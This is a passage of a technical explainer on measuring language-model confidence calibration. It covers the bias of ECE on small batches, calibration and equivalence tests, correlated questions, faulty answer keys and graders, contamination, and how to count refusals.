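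Comparing two models also takes many questions, though it helps to give both models the same ones. Some questions are hard for both, and taking the difference between the models' scores on each question removes this shared variation. Using fictional but plausible numbers, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 969 questions. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

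### Why chance raises ECE

A calibrated model's calibration gap is as likely to be slightly positive as slightly negative, so it averages zero over many batches. ECE uses absolute distances, so chance errors in both directions add to it instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has a positive ECE in almost every batch.

In a group of $n_k$ items that all have confidence $c$, the average chance distance is approximately

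$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n_k}}$$

Suppose a model always states 75% and is right 75% of the time in the long run. On batches of 40 questions, its ECE averages about 0.05. If another perfectly calibrated model instead gives 8 answers each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, its ECE averages about 0.11, because accuracy varies widely in groups that small.

On small batches, ECE therefore favors models that always state the same confidence. A model that always states 85% and is right 75% of the time has an average ECE of about 0.10 on 40 items. It is overconfident by 10 points and its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, but on average it scores slightly better than the calibrated model with five informative levels. A tester who ranked the two by ECE would often choose the wrong one.

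Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias with simulations based on image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten real classifiers, then generated artificial batches from the curves. They knew each curve's true calibration error, so they could compare it with the estimates from the batches. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models.

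ECE can also be too low, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within wide bins. Narrower bins reduce this problem but add noise. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the batch. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, use the square root of the number of items as a simple rule, or about six bins for 40 items.

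### Reducing the bias

The easiest fix is to give each bin the same number of items instead of the same width. Models often state high confidence on most questions, so equal-width bins put most items in the top bin and leave only a few in the others, where the measured accuracy is mostly noise. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins.

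Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins. The tester starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, then goes back to the last number that worked. They used both the standard ECE and this new version to choose the best correction method for each of the ten classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers with the standard ECE and for seven with the new version.

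Both remedies are hard to apply to verbalised confidence. If a model states 90% on half the batch, equal-count bins have to divide identical values arbitrarily. The rule for adding bins assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower true accuracy, which may be false for a language model, since some models state higher confidence when they are wrong, as the first section mentioned. Grouping by stated value avoids dividing identical values, but rare values form very small groups.

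A debiased estimator keeps the groups and subtracts the part of the error that chance would produce. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, use a squared version, which for group $k$ is

$$(a_k-\bar c_k)^2-\frac{1}{n_k^2}\sum_{i\in k}(y_i-c_i)^2$$

The squared gap of a group is a sum of products, in which each item's error $y_i-c_i$ is multiplied by itself and by every other item's error. The square of an error is always positive, even for a calibrated model. The products of different items' errors average zero if the model is calibrated and the items are independent. The correction removes the squared errors, so the estimate for a calibrated model averages zero.

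The model that always states 85% got 30 of 40 questions right. Its squared gap is 0.0100, and subtracting the correction of 0.0049 leaves 0.0051. The square root of that is 0.07, compared with 0.10 before the correction. For Model A, which always states 75%, the corrected squared gap is −0.0047. A true squared gap can't be negative, so this only means that the batch shows no more miscalibration than chance would produce.

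Correcting squared errors does not fully solve the problem for ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that unbiased estimation is impossible even in the simplest case, so they estimate a lower bound on the error instead. Their method divides the batch into five parts and uses four of them to learn how to correct the stated confidences, for example by lowering 90% to 80%. It then applies the correction to the remaining part and measures how much the score improves. The score is designed so that the best possible correction would improve it by exactly the calibration error. The method repeats this for each part and averages the improvements.

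A poor correction improves the score less than the best one, so the estimate is too low on average. In tests on two-outcome problems with known answers, most estimators that learned and evaluated a correction on the same items were too high in 69% to 98% of cases. The versions of the new method were too high in 13% to 34%. But Berta and colleagues used sets of 915 to 10,177 items. With 40 items, the method would have to learn each correction from 32 and evaluate it on 8.

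### Testing against simulated batches

Instead of correcting the ECE, a tester can ask how large it would be if the model were calibrated. This takes four steps:

1. Keep the 40 stated confidences as they are.
2. Draw an artificial mark for each item, with the stated confidence as its chance of being right.
3. Compute the ECE of the artificial batch with the same groups.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and compare the real ECE with the artificial ones.

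The tester rejects calibration if fewer than 5% of the artificial batches have an ECE as large as the real one. For a model that always states 75% on 40 items, the tester rejects calibration when the ECE reaches 0.15, which means 24 or fewer right answers, or 36 or more. A calibrated model with the five levels described above would reach 0.15 roughly one time in six, so an ECE of 0.15 would not be enough to reject calibration for that model.

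A variant called consistency resampling also redraws the predictions. It samples the model's observed predictions with replacement, keeping the original number, and then draws the artificial outcomes. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, tested it on 10,000 artificial sets of 250 predictions, each assigning probabilities to ten categories. It rejected a perfectly calibrated model more often than the chosen error rate allowed. The excess grew with the number of categories, so it may be smaller for answers that are only right or wrong. Keeping the stated confidences fixed avoids the problem if the items are independent, because calibration then sets each item's chance of being right equal to its stated confidence.

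Widmann and colleagues propose a test that doesn't use bins. Like the debiased estimator, it multiplies the errors of different items, but it gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident around 90%, two items near 90% tend to have errors in the same direction, so the product of those errors tends to be positive. In the simulations, the versions that used a large-sample approximation had about the right rate of false alarms and detected both miscalibrated models well. The versions with guarantees for any sample size were so conservative that they had little power.

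Older tests use simpler statistics. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares the observed number of right answers in each group with the number the model's confidence predicts. The test relies on a large-sample approximation that is doubtful for small groups. For example, a calibrated model makes only 0.4 errors on average among 8 items at 95% confidence.

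Lee and colleagues credit Spiegelhalter with a test in 1986 that uses the Brier score and suits forecasts with a limited set of values. It needs no groups. If an item's confidence $c_i$ is correct, its squared error averages $c_i(1-c_i)$ and has a variance of $(1-2c_i)^2c_i(1-c_i)$. The test compares the total squared error with its expected value:

$$Z=\frac{\sum_i\left[(c_i-y_i)^2-c_i(1-c_i)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_i(1-2c_i)^2c_i(1-c_i)}}$$

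The test rejects calibration at the 5% level when $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Model B's Brier score of 0.115 is slightly better than the 0.135 expected if it were calibrated, and its $Z$ is −0.6, so the test does not reject calibration. Model D gave the same answers with confidences of 99% and 98%. If those confidences were accurate, it would make about half an error in 40 answers on average, but it made ten. Its $Z$ is 13, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration despite the small batch.

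Spiegelhalter's test can miss miscalibration. An item with 50% confidence contributes nothing to the test because its squared error is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Overconfidence at one level can also cancel underconfidence at another. If confidence is constant at any value other than 50%, the test reduces to a test of the calibration gap.

Lee and colleagues propose T-Cal, a test for calibration errors that other tests might average out. It divides the confidence scale into bins at several resolutions, computes the debiased squared error at each, and compares each result with what a calibrated model would produce. It rejects calibration if the error is too large at any resolution. Coarse bins have enough items to reveal a small error that extends over a wide range, and fine bins can reveal errors that change sign within that range.

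Lee and colleagues designed T-Cal for confidence that can take any value. For forecasts with a few distinct values, they recommend combining it with classical tests. They also prove that no test can reliably detect calibration error from a finite batch if the error can vary arbitrarily fast as confidence changes. Testers who ask for verbalised confidence partly avoid this problem, because if a model states only 80%, 90% and 95%, they have only three accuracies to check.

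Even good tests often miss moderate calibration errors. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and allowed a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500, the tests reliably detected only errors above 10%. Their method for choosing bins missed fewer errors than the standard ECE, but these limits applied to both.

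A test of the gap can detect a 10-point error in a constant stated confidence of 90% with 86 items because it estimates only one number. It would probably have done better in these simulations too, since each model's errors were all in the same direction. However, it would miss errors that cancel out between confidence levels, and the reason to use a more demanding test is to detect them.

### When items are related

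These calculations assume that items are independent, as does Kadane and Lichtenstein's result on calibration without feedback. Batches of similar questions often violate this assumption. For example, a tester might write eight templates, such as the opening year of a bridge, the height of a dam and the length of a tunnel, and fill each with five items. A model that gets one dam's height wrong may be more likely to get the others wrong.

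If each template has $m$ items and the marks of two items from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the overall accuracy is larger than for independent items by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With five items per template and a correlation of 0.5 between items from the same template, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 3, so 40 items carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. If 30 of the 40 answers are right, a Wilson interval based on 13 items runs from about 48% to 91%, so the batch can't rule out a constant stated confidence of either 50% or 90%. Detecting a 10-point error would take about 258 items instead of 86.

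Adding items to the same templates helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of items from one template gives only as much information as two independent items, so eight templates can never give more information than 16 independent items. The tester gains more by writing new templates.

The correlation is rarely known in advance, but clustered standard errors estimate its effect from the marks. For each template, the tester adds up the differences between its marks and the overall accuracy. The tester then squares these totals, sums the squares, divides by $n^2$ and takes the square root to get the standard error. If errors are scattered evenly, positive and negative differences mostly cancel within a template and its total is small. If whole templates are right or wrong, the totals are large. Suppose the model gets every item right in six templates and every item wrong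 in the other two. The accuracy is still 75%, but the standard error is 15 points instead of 7, because the batch behaves like eight items instead of 40.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on standard errors in evaluations of Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. To test calibration, the tester would apply the same method to the differences between confidence and mark.

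With only a few templates, clustered standard errors are unreliable too. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage across different sizes. It assumes that the language model has an overall accuracy and that its accuracy on each template varies around that value. The parameter $d$ controls how much the templates differ. The correlation within templates is $1/(1+d)$, so $d=1$ gives the 0.5 used in the example.

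To compute the interval, the tester draws many random pairs of overall accuracy and $d$ and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of right answers in each template. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies. The tests of calibration described above would need a similar adjustment, because simulated batches with independent marks vary too little when the real marks are related. Without it, a calibrated model could fail a test because its errors came in clusters.

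### Repeated runs of the same question

Asking each of 40 questions ten times produces 400 answers, but not 400 independent items. The repeated runs measure how much the model's answer to each question varies, without adding information about other questions the tester might have asked.

Miller separates these two sources of uncertainty. If $x_i$ is the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its marks on that question, and the tester asks each question $K$ times, the variance of the measured accuracy is

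$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\text{average of }\sigma_i^2}{K}\right)$$

More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the chances of a right answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 divided by $K$. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Asking 40 questions ten times each would give the same variance as asking 100 questions once, and unlimited runs would match 120.

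Running the same questions again adds nothing if the model gives the same answer every time. If every question had the same 75% chance of a right answer on each run, a repeat would be as informative as a new question. Repeats can add little on factual questions, because a model that has learned a wrong date may keep giving it, as happened with some of the errors in the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues.

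The tester should therefore average the marks and stated confidences for each question and compute the standard error from the 40 averages. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, just to make results more stable. In his example, a model with the temperature set to zero always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the accuracy itself, so the batch no longer measures the model as people use it.

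### Showing that a model is close to calibrated

Failing to reject calibration does not show that a model is calibrated. The batch with 30 of 40 right fails to reject a constant stated confidence of 65%, 75% or 85%, and at most one of these can match the model's true accuracy. Tests on smaller batches reject less often, so if passing counted as success, a tester could get a good result for almost any model by asking fewer questions.

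Lee and colleagues make the same point about their own test. They add that people may treat a model that passes as calibrated until there is evidence to the contrary. This is more reasonable after thousands of items than after 40, when the model could easily be overconfident by 10 points. Berta and colleagues' estimates have a similar limitation. They are too low on average, so a high value suggests miscalibration, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

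Showing that a model's miscalibration is below a certain margin requires an equivalence test, which must reject the null hypothesis that the miscalibration is at least that large. Lee and colleagues also discuss a test that tolerates small errors, but its null hypothesis is that the error is small, and failing to reject that hypothesis does not show that it is true.

Suppose a model always states 75% confidence and the tester accepts a gap of up to 5 points between confidence and accuracy. The test must reject both a true accuracy of 70% or less and one of 80% or more, each at the 5% level. The tester can do this by computing a 90% interval for the accuracy, which leaves 5% on each side, and checking that all of it lies between 70% and 80%. If the model answers 30 of 40 questions correctly, its observed accuracy is 75%, but the interval runs from 62% to 84%, so the test doesn't show that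 the true gap is less than 5 points. With 488 correct out of 650, the interval runs from 72% to 78%, and the tester can conclude that it is.

If the model is exactly calibrated, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of this result is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,c(1-c)}{\delta^2}$$

where $c$ is the constant confidence and $\delta$ the margin. For a 5-point margin, this gives about 640 items at 75% confidence and about 310 at 90%. A 10-point margin needs a quarter as many. If the model is really 2 points off, the test with a 5-point margin needs roughly twice as many items, because the true accuracy is closer to the limit.

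The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the marks, because otherwise they could always choose one just wide enough for the model to pass. The intended use can determine the margin. In the earlier example, looking up a date was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above 20%. If the model states 90% confidence on every answer, a user who trusts it and checks nothing makes the right decision as long as the true accuracy is above 80%, so only overconfidence of 10 points or more would matter. If the true accuracy is 90%, about 83 independent items give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 80%.

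If a model's stated confidence varies, the interval for the gap at each level of stated confidence must fall within the margin. An equivalence test of the overall gap can miss errors because overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence at another. For Model B and a margin of 5 points, testing each level would take about 310 items at 90% stated confidence and about 820 at 40%.

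## Fixing the correct answers

The tests and intervals so far assume that every mark is right. Measuring calibration requires marks as well as stated confidences, because without marks there is no accuracy to compare the confidences with. A mark can be wrong because the answer key lists a wrong answer, or because the grader (the person or program that compares the model's answer with the key) misjudges whether the two match.

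### Where correct answers come from

A program can compute the answers to arithmetic questions, such as those Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3, and can generate as many new questions as the tester wants. The calculation is rarely wrong, but its formula or inputs may be. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. The audit found faults that included wrongly extracted inputs, wrong rules for combining them, and impossible questions that a model should decline to answer.

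Documented facts, such as the opening dates of bridges, are easy to look up, but sources can disagree. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. While comparing sources, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The original set has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues treated these as redundant, but a calibration test could use them as a batch of similar questions. Some use the word "founded" and others "created", which may refer to different dates.

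Where no formula or reference work gives the answer, testers rely on answer keys written by experts. These keys can cover very difficult questions, but few people can check them.

Later events determine the answers to forecasting questions. If the event happens after the model's training ends, the answer can't have been in the training data. The tester has to wait for the outcome, though, and people may dispute the answer if the question is loosely worded. Outcomes may also be related, since one election can settle many questions at once.

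For some questions, the tester knows the true probability. If the tester asks a model how likely it is that a card drawn from a shuffled deck is a heart, the correct reply is 25%. The tester can check a single reply against that figure, without using a batch of questions or marking answers right or wrong. But this only tests whether the model can work out a probability, not whether its confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy.

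### What a wrong key does to the scores

Suppose a model states 95% on every question and is right 95% of the time, but a random 5% of the answer keys are wrong. If the questions ask for a date or a name, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong key. The measured accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The model is perfectly calibrated but looks almost 5 points overconfident, and its Brier score nearly doubles, from 0.048 to 0.090.

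Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give a general formula. Let $b$ be the chance that a right answer receives a right mark, and $f$ the chance that a wrong answer does. If the true accuracy at some confidence level is $m$, the measured accuracy will on average be

$$f+(b-f)\,m$$

In the example, $b$ is 0.95 and $f$ is about zero. On yes-or-no questions, a wrong key also marks wrong answers as right, so $f$ is 0.05 and the measured accuracy is 90.5%.

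Adding more questions doesn't help. With about 200 questions, the test from the previous section would wrongly reject calibration for this model 80% of the time, and with more it would almost always do so. Hanada and Futami add that averaging several annotators' marks, or taking a majority vote, does not in general remove the bias either.

Faulty answer keys lower the measured accuracy of strong models most. Out of 1,000 questions, the model that is right 95% of the time makes 50 real errors, and the faulty keys add about 48 false ones, so almost half of its apparent errors come from the keys. A model that is right 30% of the time makes 700 real errors, and the keys add only 15 false ones. Within a batch, answers given with 99% confidence likewise lose more measured accuracy than answers given with 50%. Wrong keys also limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. *Jais 3* (2026)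 cites a limit of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, a set of Arabic questions. A model that stated 99% confidence and was always right would look 3 points overconfident there.

Discrimination suffers too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens to AUROC when marking errors are unrelated to confidence. If $r$ is the share of "right" marks that are correct and $w$ the share of "wrong" marks that are correct, their result simplifies to

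$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(r + w - 1)$$

For the model with 95% accuracy, $r$ is about 1 but $w$ is only 0.51, so a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.68. For a model that is right half the time, $w$ is 0.95 and the same true AUROC would be measured as 0.83. A tester who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the more accurate model is worse at recognising its errors.

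If the tester knows the error rates, they can calculate true accuracy from measured accuracy. Here, that is 0.9025 / 0.95 = 0.95. The tester can estimate the error rates by carefully rechecking a sample of items. Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate them from two annotators who mark the same items, under assumptions including that the annotators err independently and that their error rates don't vary with the model's confidence. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that for random errors, this kind of correction requires only the average error rate in each confidence group, not a list of the faulty items.

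### When key errors fall on hard questions

Errors in the answer key may not be random. The model's measured accuracy would stay at 95% if all the wrong keys fell on questions it gets wrong anyway, but would drop to 90% if they all fell on questions it gets right. Random errors lower measured accuracy nearly as much as this worst case, because a strong model gets most questions right.

A wrong answer key also makes an easy question look hard, since models that know the answer are marked wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions. On 94 questions, no model gave the answer in the key, and at least eight agreed on a different one. An audit rejected the key for 59 of the 94.

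Anyone who builds a difficult batch from questions that models miss will therefore collect wrong keys. The 95% model would seem to miss about 98 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of those would have wrong keys. In a batch of only the missed questions, the share of wrong keys would rise from 5% to 51%, and the model's 95% confidence would look far too high. Haas and colleagues ran this risk when they cut down SimpleQA, because they favored questions that three leading models had all missed. They compared the sources only after most of this selection.

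### Audits of answer keys

Most audits use disagreement between models and the answer key to decide which questions to check. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen widely used benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model seemed to get wrong. They removed 26 of 300 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K as badly written, and between 41 and 86 of the 250 questions sampled from each of three reading-comprehension benchmarks. For most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures.

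These counts are lower bounds, because the method can't find a faulty item if every model's answer matches the key. Checking only apparent failures also biases the correction, since it can raise a model's accuracy but never lower it. *From Small to Large* partly avoided this by including 60 questions that all twelve models had solved in its audit. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, wasn't shown the models' answers or which group a question came from. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined each objection. Of 612 questions, 125 remained flagged, though the judgements came from models rather than physicians. Removing those 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points.

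The clearest evidence on stated confidence comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts re-examine all 2,500. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. They then compared models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Their calibration error resembles ECE but squares the distances:

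| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, full set | 33% | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2, revised questions | 14% | 52% | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full set | 39% | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, revised questions | 20% | 50% | 59 | 27 |

For all seven models in the results, the repairs lowered calibration error on the full set by about as many points as they raised accuracy. That would happen if the models stated about the same confidence as before while more of their answers were marked correct. The repairs changed some questions as well as answer keys, so wrong keys don't account for the whole effect. Most of the calibration error remained, so faulty items explain only part of the overconfidence on this set.

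When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty problem statements, the models' mean confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points. If models state lower confidence on faulty questions and are also marked wrong on them, the faults can make discrimination look better than it is.

Automatic screening can direct an audit but not replace it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to find suspicious items. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It also found that some errors had been copied from older question sets. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) had less success using the probabilities models assign to the answer options. Its signals caught only two to four of the nine flawed items that experts had found among 373 questions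 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set.

In a small batch, a person can check every suspicious item. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that two of the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam had wrong answer keys. Two such errors can lower measured accuracy by 8 percentage points, more than many of the calibration gaps a tester would want to detect.

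### Errors by graders

A grader can make mistakes even with a perfect key. A program can easily check whether two dates give the same year, but names and sentences have many acceptable forms, so researchers often ask another language model whether an answer matches the key. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) checked such a grader on 500 answers. Of these, 286 exactly matched the key or a listed alternative. People reviewed the other 214 and agreed with the grader on 210. Correcting the two marks they judged wrong left the ECE of verbalised confidence at 0.19.

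Other tasks are harder to grade. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims made in peer reviews, found that automatic labels agreed with people on 90.3% of 300 claims. A grader can also make one kind of error more often than the other. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked an automatic fact-checker's labels. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. The researchers deliberately balanced the labels in the sample, so these figures don't give the overall error rate. But a grader that wrongly rejects answers far more often than it wrongly accepts them will make a model look overconfident.

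Human marks need checking too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if the markers' error rates are unknown, one human mark per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. The tester needs more than one mark per answer, or a sample on which experts have settled any disagreements.

Grading errors are most misleading when they correlate with the model's stated confidence. Model B got 26 of 28 bridges right at 90% confidence and 4 of 12 at 40%. If it wrote its 90% answers firmly and hedged its 40% answers, the tone might sway the grader, who could then accept both wrong answers at 90% and reject two of the four right answers at 40%. Measured accuracy would still be 75% and the calibration gap would still be zero, but AUROC would rise from 0.83 to 0.97.

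Santilli and colleagues showed this problem with answer length. They compared eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, using seven marking methods. Some marking methods counted words shared with the reference answer, and many of these favored short answers. Several uncertainty estimates also depended on length, because multiplying more token probabilities gives a smaller product. As a result, answer length alone appeared to be a competitive measure of uncertainty under word-overlap marking, but it ranked last when a language model did the marking. On 450 answers that people had also marked, language-model graders agreed best with the human marks.

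Those experiments covered signals such as token probabilities, agreement among samples and trained classifiers. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could have a similar effect for verbalised confidence, but they did not test this. They also warn against using the same model to answer and to grade, since it may mark its own mistakes as correct. *JudgeBench* (2024) cites earlier findings that model judges tend to pick the longer of two responses, so a grader that does well with a reference answer may not do well without one. A simple precaution is to remove the stated confidence and any commentary before grading, so the grader gets only the question, the bare answer and the key.

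### Questions with several correct answers

An answer key can be correct but incomplete. If a question asks for a painkiller sold without a prescription and the key lists only ibuprofen, a model that correctly answers "acetaminophen" is marked wrong.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, studied such questions with complete keys. They wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, such as a request to name one person who won a given award between two dates. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the topic or the template. Ten experts checked the underlying facts. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent:

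| | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Verbalised confidence, one answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Verbalised confidence, several candidates | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |

Accuracy rose because the model had more ways to be right, but confidence fell. It fell most when the model had to list several candidates with a confidence for each, and when confidence was measured by agreement among repeated answers. Agreement falls because a model that knows several correct answers will alternate between them. If 6 of 20 replies name one correct drug and 12 name another, 18 replies are right, but agreement with the first drug is only 30%. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one correct answer, but 26 points below it on questions with six.

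Ordinary verbalised confidence hardly changed. Its calibration gap shrank from 47 to 31 points, almost entirely because the questions became easier to get right. Mixing questions with different numbers of correct answers can therefore change a batch's calibration gap even when the model judges its answers in the same way. The tester can avoid this by wording every question to have one correct answer, or by keeping the number constant and listing every acceptable answer in the key.

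### Answers the model has seen in training

Contamination means that the test questions and their answers were in the model's training data. Reading about one bridge may help a model answer questions about similar bridges, but memorising the answers to 40 questions helps it with only those 40. If a model always states 95% confidence and gets 92% of a published batch right but only 70% of new questions, the published batch makes it look almost calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 25 points on new questions.

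Wrong answer keys can help reveal contamination, because a model that is accurate on the subject should disagree with them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. One agreed with the labels detected as wrong 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Contamination could explain this, but so could excessive tuning to that benchmark. Testers can reduce the risk of contamination by writing new questions and keeping them private, generating new calculations, or asking about events after the model's training ended.

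### Using the same marks twice

Some testers ask for confidence in words, which they must turn into probabilities before computing ECE. Suppose a model's stated confidence is "fairly sure" for 20 bridges, of which it gets 13 right, and "sure" for another 20, of which it gets 17 right. The tester could translate the phrases as 65% and 85%. The ECE on these 40 bridges would then be zero, whatever two phrases the model had used, because the tester copied the accuracies into the confidences.

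A fair test needs held-out items that played no role in the translation. The tester can fit the probabilities on one half of the batch, evaluate them on the other, then swap the halves and average the results. Items from the same template should stay in the same half, since their errors may be related. Even if 65% and 85% were the true long-run accuracies, the ECE on 40 new bridges would still average about 0.07 by chance alone. Wang and colleagues likewise tuned their method's thresholds on 20% of their questions and tested it on the rest.

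When the model states its confidence as a number, the tester doesn't need to translate phrases into numbers and can use the whole batch as the test. Calculating AUROC doesn't require that translation either, if the tester has ranked the phrases in advance.

Holding out part of the data doesn't protect against faulty marks, because both parts contain the same kind of errors. In experiments by Hanada and Futami, adjusting confidence to fit unreliable marks could worsen calibration against the true answers. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels and adjusted their confidence on a slice of the same data. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, mean confidence ended up 12 points below accuracy, while classifiers with clean labels were about 7 points overconfident. The experiment did not separate the effect of training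 on wrong labels from the effect of adjusting confidence on them.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

A model may decline to answer, and the way a tester counts refusals can change the result completely. Haas and colleagues report these figures for two models on their cleaned set:

| Model | Share attempted | Right, of attempted | Right, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 53.8% | 50.9% |
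| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 54.1% | 19.2% |

If both models stated 54% confidence whenever they answered, a tester who dropped the refusals would find almost no calibration gap for either. This would fairly describe the answers they gave, but Claude Opus 4's answers cover barely a third of the questions, probably the easier ones for it, and its accuracy on them would be a poor estimate of its base rate on the whole batch.

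If a refusal counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, its squared error is zero, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect Brier score. The tester can instead require a best guess and a confidence for every question, but the results may not reflect how the model normally behaves. If the tester allows refusals, the report should include the number of refusals and the accuracy on both attempted questions and all questions. Two models are easiest to compare on the questions that both attempted.

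Refusals are also hard to recognise. Haas and colleagues count a hedged reply as an attempt only if it commits to one answer. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which tests models on Korean factual questions, found that its automatic grader too often labelled wrong answers "not attempted", for example when a model invented a reason for not knowing. For one model, the grader agreed with human experts on 75% of the decisions between "not attempted" and "incorrect". Stricter instructions raised this to 98%.

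Some replies contain an answer but no usable confidence, because they give a range such as "between 60% and 90%" or stop before the number when the model reaches its length limit. Models tend to reason longer on hard questions, so dropping these replies can make the model look more accurate than it is. The tester can find the largest possible effect by counting the dropped replies as all wrong and then as all right. If 6 of 40 replies are unusable and 27 of the other 34 answers are right, accuracy is 79% on the usable replies and between 68% and 83% on the whole batch.

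### Checks that need no correct answers

Without knowing the correct answers, a tester can still check whether a model's stated confidences are consistent with each other. The model should give similar confidences when asked the same question twice, and its probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive answers should add up to one. A model that always states 90% confidence in its own answers passes the first check, whatever its accuracy.

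The second check can reveal some miscalibration without the tester looking up any correct answers. For each of 40 bridges, the tester asks the model in separate conversations how likely the bridge is to have opened before 1930 and how likely it is to have opened in 1930 or later. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so 40 of the 80 statements are true whatever the dates are. If the model's mean confidence in the 80 statements is 65%, it is overconfident by 15 points on them.

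Agreement between models can't replace the answer key either. On 94 medical questions, most models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, but the audit kept the key's answer for 35 of them. If the audit was right about those 35, at least eight models made the same mistake on each.

Passing such checks doesn't show that a model is calibrated. A model could give 95% to every false statement about the bridges and 5% to every true one. The confidences in each pair would add up to 100%, and the mean confidence would be exactly 50%, as it should be. The ECE would be 0.95, but the tester would need the opening dates to find that out.

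## Experiments on how confidence is asked for

The same model can look well or badly calibrated on the same questions and answer key, depending on how the tester asks for its confidence. Asking for confidence is called elicitation, and it involves choosing the wording of the request, the scale, when the model gives its number, and how many questions share a prompt. Several experiments change one of these choices while keeping the questions the same.

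### The range and grain of the scale

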